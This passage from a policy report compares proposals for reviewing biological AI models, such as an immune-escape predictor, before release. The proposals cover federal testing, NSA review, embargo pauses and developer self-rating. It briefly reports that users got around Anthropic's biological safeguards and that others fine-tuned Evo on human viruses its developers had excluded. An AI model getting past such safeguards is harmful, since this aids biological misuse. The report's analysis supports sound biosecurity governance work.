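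Bloomfield and colleagues wanted regulators to be able to change the criteria as the technology changed. Pannu, who had co-led the 2024 proposal, testified to a House of Representatives subcommittee in 2025 (*Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*). She asked Congress to let CAISI, the American testing institute, define the capabilities of concern and revisit the list at least every six months. Such a list would probably include immune-escape prediction, so it could cover the university's model however little computing power the group used. Pannu also wanted CAISI to develop ways to evaluate models before development and before release, and to link the results to standards for reducing risk.

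*Deterrence by Resilience*, published in August 2026 by Harvard's Belfer Center, also recommends compulsory biosecurity evaluations before deployment. A federal body such as CAISI would set the standards for testing and risk assessment. After deployment, developers would have to monitor for misuse and report incidents. The rules would apply to advanced AI models and automated laboratories that exceed defined thresholds for computing power and biological capability. The university's model would be too small if it had to exceed both thresholds, but it might qualify if a dangerous capability alone were enough.

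The centre also proposes tighter control over sensitive biological datasets, with a dedicated federal office in charge. This could affect the group before any evaluation does, because the group might have to apply for access to some of its training data.

Under a Belfer Center recommendation for frontier models, the government would define the safety outcomes and license private auditors to enforce them, so officials would need fewer testers of their own. But pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that a licence does little to keep auditors honest if the companies they audit can choose and pay them.

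### A bill that names the reviewer

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the Commerce Department would write the regulations and the National Security Agency (NSA) would review the models. Developers of "covered foundation models" would give the NSA access to each model and information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

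The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment, but if the government missed the deadline, they could deploy the model anyway. This protects developers from an agency that never answers, but an understaffed agency could run out of time and let a dangerous model through.

The university's model would probably fall outside the bill, because a narrow predictor of viral mutations is not a foundation model in the usual sense. The NSA is also an odd choice to review a biological model, because it has deep expertise in cybersecurity and staff with security clearances but would have to bring in most of its virologists from elsewhere. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and clearances to replace a government review, but for an immune-escape model, knowledge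 of virology would matter at least as much as a clearance.

Other bills would not require anyone to review biological AI models. The Future of AI Innovation Act would give CAISI a permanent legal basis, but its sponsors describe the standards CAISI would develop as voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Senator Tom Cotton's bill focuses on DNA orders. It would also require an assessment of existing federal biosecurity powers and a plan to close the gaps, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The bill could therefore eventually lead to a rule on models. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by the time a new Congress starts in January 2027.

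### Pausing between training and release

Trump and colleagues would use the "embargo window", the time between a developer discovering a worrying capability and releasing the model to the public. The window would open based on what the model had done in a test, not on its name, size or maker.

Suppose the university group tests its finished model and finds that it ranks known escape mutations very accurately. Under this proposal, the pause would begin with a written account of the result that caused concern, the evidence needed for release, the evaluators invited and the authority that will decide. Independent auditors would check the group's claims. Public health agencies and others who could prepare defences would also get access.

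The auditors should consider what the model might do with more data, as well as what it can do now. They could ask whether a user with private laboratory data could make the model much more accurate.

Once the group and its reviewers had met the published criteria, the group would release the model and then publish an account of what had changed during the pause. Trump and colleagues describe this as a bargain in which developers get temporary secrecy and the public gets useful work.

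The proposal requires someone to have authority over the release but does not say who that would be at a university, which is the most difficult appointment to make. It also has no way to make the group run the test that would reveal the need for a pause, or start the pause itself. Trump and colleagues suggest beginning with pilots on defined problems, such as how a model affects DNA screening, and using the results to guide any formal rules.

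### Letting developers rate their own models

Carter and Butchello, in their framework for NTI, give most of the work to the developer. The developer would rate its model's misuse potential on a four-level scale during development, ideally with help from biosecurity experts, and choose a form of access to match. It could openly release the code, data and weights together only if the model was rated level 1, the lowest.

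The level 3 example is a model that designs variants of a virus commonly used in gene therapy so that they evade existing immunity. It is unlikely to work for other viruses. The level 4 example uses genomes of high-risk pathogens and new experimental data on what different variants do. The university's model falls somewhere between these examples because it covers several human viruses, but the group has produced no new laboratory data.

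At level 3, the group could give the full model to identifiable users with a legitimate reason to want it. It might check a user's identity by video call and look for publications or other links to science. At level 4, users would also need a specific project, and the group could ask for grant documents or contact a colleague who knew about the work. The checks would be lighter at both levels if the group hosted the model instead of giving users the weights. Anyone who received the weights would have to agree not to pass them on.

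This framework would rule out the group's planned open release even at level 2. In that respect it is stricter than the 2024 proposal for a law, which would probably not cover the model. But it relies on the group to rate itself honestly and accept the result. A group determined to publish could choose level 1 by arguing that its model only scores mutations, and nobody would have the power to correct it.

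The following table shows who would do each part of the work for the university's model.

| Proposal | What starts the review | Who tests or judges | Who decides on open release | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanke and colleagues | Lead scientist or funder, before training | University board or funder, from the plan and data | The group, unless its funder or university sets conditions | No checker named |
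| Bloomfield and colleagues | A legal duty, only if the group adds sensitive private data | Independent evaluators, by testing the model | A federal agency | Rules to account for fine-tuning |
| Belfer Center | Federal thresholds, which the model may not meet | Evaluators following federal standards | Depends on the federal rules | Misuse monitoring and incident reports |
| American AI Security Act | Federal regulations, which probably exclude the model | The NSA | The NSA, unless the government misses its deadline | New review after a substantial change |
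| Trump and colleagues | A worrying test result, after training | Outside auditors and other specialists | An authority named when the pause begins | Public account of what changed |
| Carter and Butchello | The group, during development | The group, ideally with experts | The group | Monitoring, if the group hosts the model |

### Guessing early or testing late

Trump and colleagues describe the choice between early and late review as an example of Collingridge's dilemma, from a 1980 book on controlling technology. The dilemma is that people have the most control over a technology's direction early on, when they know little about its effects, and lose control as the evidence improves.

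Critics of early review can say that the university board would be guessing at the model's risk. Before training, the board would know the purpose, the data and the release plan, but not whether the model would predict immune escape better than existing tools. If the model turned out to be mediocre, the group might have spent money on managed access unnecessarily. The risk would be even harder to guess for a broad foundation model.

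Hanke and colleagues accept that experts will disagree about what developers can "reasonably" anticipate. They want standard criteria, a second reviewer for each case, and an anonymised registry of past decisions. With the registry, developers could see how reviewers had treated similar models, and researchers could measure how often reviewers disagreed and revise any criteria that caused problems.

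If the board reviewed the project early, it could question the choice of viruses or ask the funder to pay for hosting. The choice of viruses and the hosting arrangements would be much harder to change after the group had trained the model and written the paper. The usual reason for early review is that developers can still remove dangerous data, but removing the viral data here would defeat the purpose of the model.

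Late reviewers would have a model to test, but their results might not hold for long. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how, within weeks of the first Evo model's release, other scientists fine-tuned it on viruses that infect humans, which its developers had deliberately left out of the training data. The scientists used a harmless family of viruses, but their work showed how quickly a released model can change. A late review of an open-weight model therefore has to include some fine-tuning, or it will measure only what the model can do at release.

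The "if-then" commitments that Hanke and colleagues suggest can connect the two stages. Following their example, the university group could promise in its grant application to offer only managed access if tests show that the model can predict viable, high-fitness variants of viruses outside its training data. A reviewer would then not need to guess how good the model will be, and the group would know in advance how a bad result would restrict access.

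Someone other than the group would still have to run the later test. The board that approved the plan might be reluctant to admit that it had been too optimistic. An assessor chosen by the funder would have less reason to defend that decision.

### Harmless models and careless developers

A compulsory scheme must define which models need review, and that definition can easily fail. One based on computing thresholds and private data would miss the model in the university example. Reviewing every model trained on viral data would catch it, along with many that design vaccines or study harmless viruses. For this reason, Hanke and colleagues call for highly selective triggers and quick reviews. They also warn that adding these reviews to university boards' existing duties without more staff could make both kinds of review worse.

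Supporters of compulsory review could accept a fairly broad trigger for desk assessments, which take little work, and a narrow one for full testing.

Voluntary schemes would place most of the burden on the developers who least need supervision. A careful group would flag its immune-escape model, rate it at level 3 or 4 and perhaps delay releasing the weights, while a careless group would do none of this and might not know that the schemes exist.

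The Belfer Center proposes encouraging cooperation by combining legal duties with rewards, including tax credits, preference in government purchasing, protection from liability and priority access to federal testing facilities. Companies might respond to all of these. Tax credits and purchasing preferences would mean little to most university laboratories, but free testing and protection from liability could be useful to them.

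Even a compulsory US scheme would leave gaps. Bloomfield and colleagues examined 59 publications describing biological models and found that 58% had at least one US author, as did 18 of the top 20 models by computing power. A US law could therefore reach most of the largest models, but a small immune-escape model could easily come from a group with no US author. The figures date from 2024, and the field has grown a great deal since then.

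### Is required review justified yet?

Some scientists think the danger is too speculative to justify new legal duties. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, published in October 2026 by the defence publication War on the Rocks, describes Claus Wilke and David Bellamy as AI experts with experience in synthetic virus design who dismiss the threat. According to the article, sceptics believe that virus design is so hard that AI won't add anything beyond what the best humans can do, and that attackers would need too much expert help to produce the virus. The article is critical of this view, so the two scientists might put it differently.

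The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for Congress updated in November, notes that AI-generated designs may not be viable or dangerous. The options it lists include passing new legislation and leaving the matter to the executive branch. Rivera stresses the potential benefits of biological models for vaccines, farming and medicine, and argues that measures to reduce the risk should be proportionate to it.

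Bloomfield and colleagues, who support a law, conceded in 2024 that they did not expect their proposed evaluations to show substantial risk from the models of the time. They were concerned about future models, because scientists could already produce good data on what makes pathogens dangerous and would probably soon produce more of it at lower cost. They wrote that the ingredients for a highly concerning model "may already exist or soon will".

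The evidence has become somewhat stronger since then. Researchers have made working bacteriophages from AI-generated genomes, and the RAND and CLTR index lists 13 tools as needing action. The War on the Rocks article, whose author works on AI-assisted bioengineering, argues that AI tools already let moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses, but can't invent new viruses from nothing or replace the physical supplies needed to make a virus. If that is right, a model that predicts immune escape in known viruses deserves more attention than a hypothetical model that designs new ones.

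Evidence about actual misuse is still hard to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that people had got around the biological safeguards on its general-purpose models. The Congressional Research Service points out that Anthropic described these people as working scientists and did not claim they meant harm. These cases are also weak evidence about the misuse of biological AI models, which have different users and usually no company monitoring their use.

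Sceptics can also argue that governments should concentrate on the physical steps. On 5 November 2026 the White House released a policy requiring recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers that check both customers and sequences. Its duties fall mainly on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of biological models. The policy strengthens the later, physical barrier at least for buyers with federal money, but those without it would not have to follow the purchasing rule.

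The usual answer to the sceptics is that safeguards take time. RAND (2026) warned in August that some will take years to build and test, and that waiting until the risk is undeniable would leave a dangerous gap. This is a good reason to train assessors and develop tests now, but a weaker reason to make every developer take those tests, since a government could build the capacity first and require its use later.

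Open weights strengthen the case for acting early because nobody can recall them. Proof that an immune-escape model had helped someone cause harm would come too late to restrict that model. A required review is also a much smaller step than a ban, since the university group could still publish its model if outside reviewers found little to worry about.

That reply holds only if reviewers can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. If the tests are poor, a legal requirement could delay good research and give dangerous models official approval. This is probably the best argument for the gradual approach of Hanke and colleagues, who would try the reviews on real projects before making them compulsory. But the trial would mostly involve developers who volunteered, so it would reveal little about careless ones.

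Supporters and sceptics could still agree now on what evidence would justify a requirement. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) recalls a 2023 case in which H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. His team had already decided to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency. They compared data from nearby hospitals with data from earlier years, found nothing unusual and did not alert the president. Having an agreed trigger protected them from both overreacting and missing a real outbreak.

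Panjabi wants similar triggers for AI and biology, each tied to a specific action, and independent evaluators who test models before deployment. Legislators could decide in advance that review of biological models will become compulsory once, for example, two independent teams show that a public model accurately predicts immune escape for viruses it was not trained on. People who doubt that this will happen soon would lose little by agreeing to it. But somebody would have to run those tests regularly, and a public model's weights might already be on thousands of computers by the time it passed them.
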